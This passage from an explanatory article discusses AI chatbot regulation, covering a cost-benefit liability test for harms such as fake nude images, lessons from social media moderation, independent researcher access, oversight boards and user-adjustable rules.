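Competition is therefore a good reason not to ban slanted or mistaken answers to adults who can look elsewhere. But when the harm falls on outsiders, the law has to give the company a reason to care about them. Zhang's own liability proposal could help. Courts would first confirm that real harm had occurred, then compare the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. If a check on edited photographs would cost $100,000 and prevent 50 fake nudes that each cause $10,000 of harm, the company should have installed it.

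### Lessons from social media

Governments have argued about harmful content on social media for two decades, and Appel thinks they can avoid repeating some mistakes with AI. Social media and AI companies both decide what content people see, use methods that outsiders can't inspect, and face accusations of bias. But a social network usually removes a post after someone publishes it, whereas a chatbot's developer shapes the answer before the user sees it. The user may not realise that the chatbot has left something out. A law that only requires companies to count removed posts would therefore reveal little about a chatbot.

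Appel recommends that companies explain their decisions, consult users and give independent researchers access to their systems. Researchers need stable access, adequate documentation, freedom to publish and legal protection for good-faith work. A promise of access is not enough, even when a law supports the request, as X showed when it refused to give the Delft researchers data on Grok. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of experts that reviews disputed decisions about posts, is another model, though critics set up a rival board to demand more independence.

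She also suggests letting users choose some of the rules, as communities do on the social network Mastodon. This could settle many disputes about tone or political balance, since two people can use differently adjusted chatbots without harming each other. Disputes about intimate images can't be settled this way, because the person pictured doesn't choose the settings.

Appel also wants AI companies to hire more staff to deal with abuse, including people who know the languages and politics of the countries where their products are used, and to test whether their measures work. Social media companies learned to use warnings, strikes and temporary limits before a ban, an approach that would suit a chatbot whose filter often makes mistakes. She concedes that researchers still haven't fully measured the effects of social media, and that the industry's self-regulation did not always work. Many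 of her recommendations would cost companies money and mainly benefit people who aren't their customers, so leaving them voluntary would be unwise.
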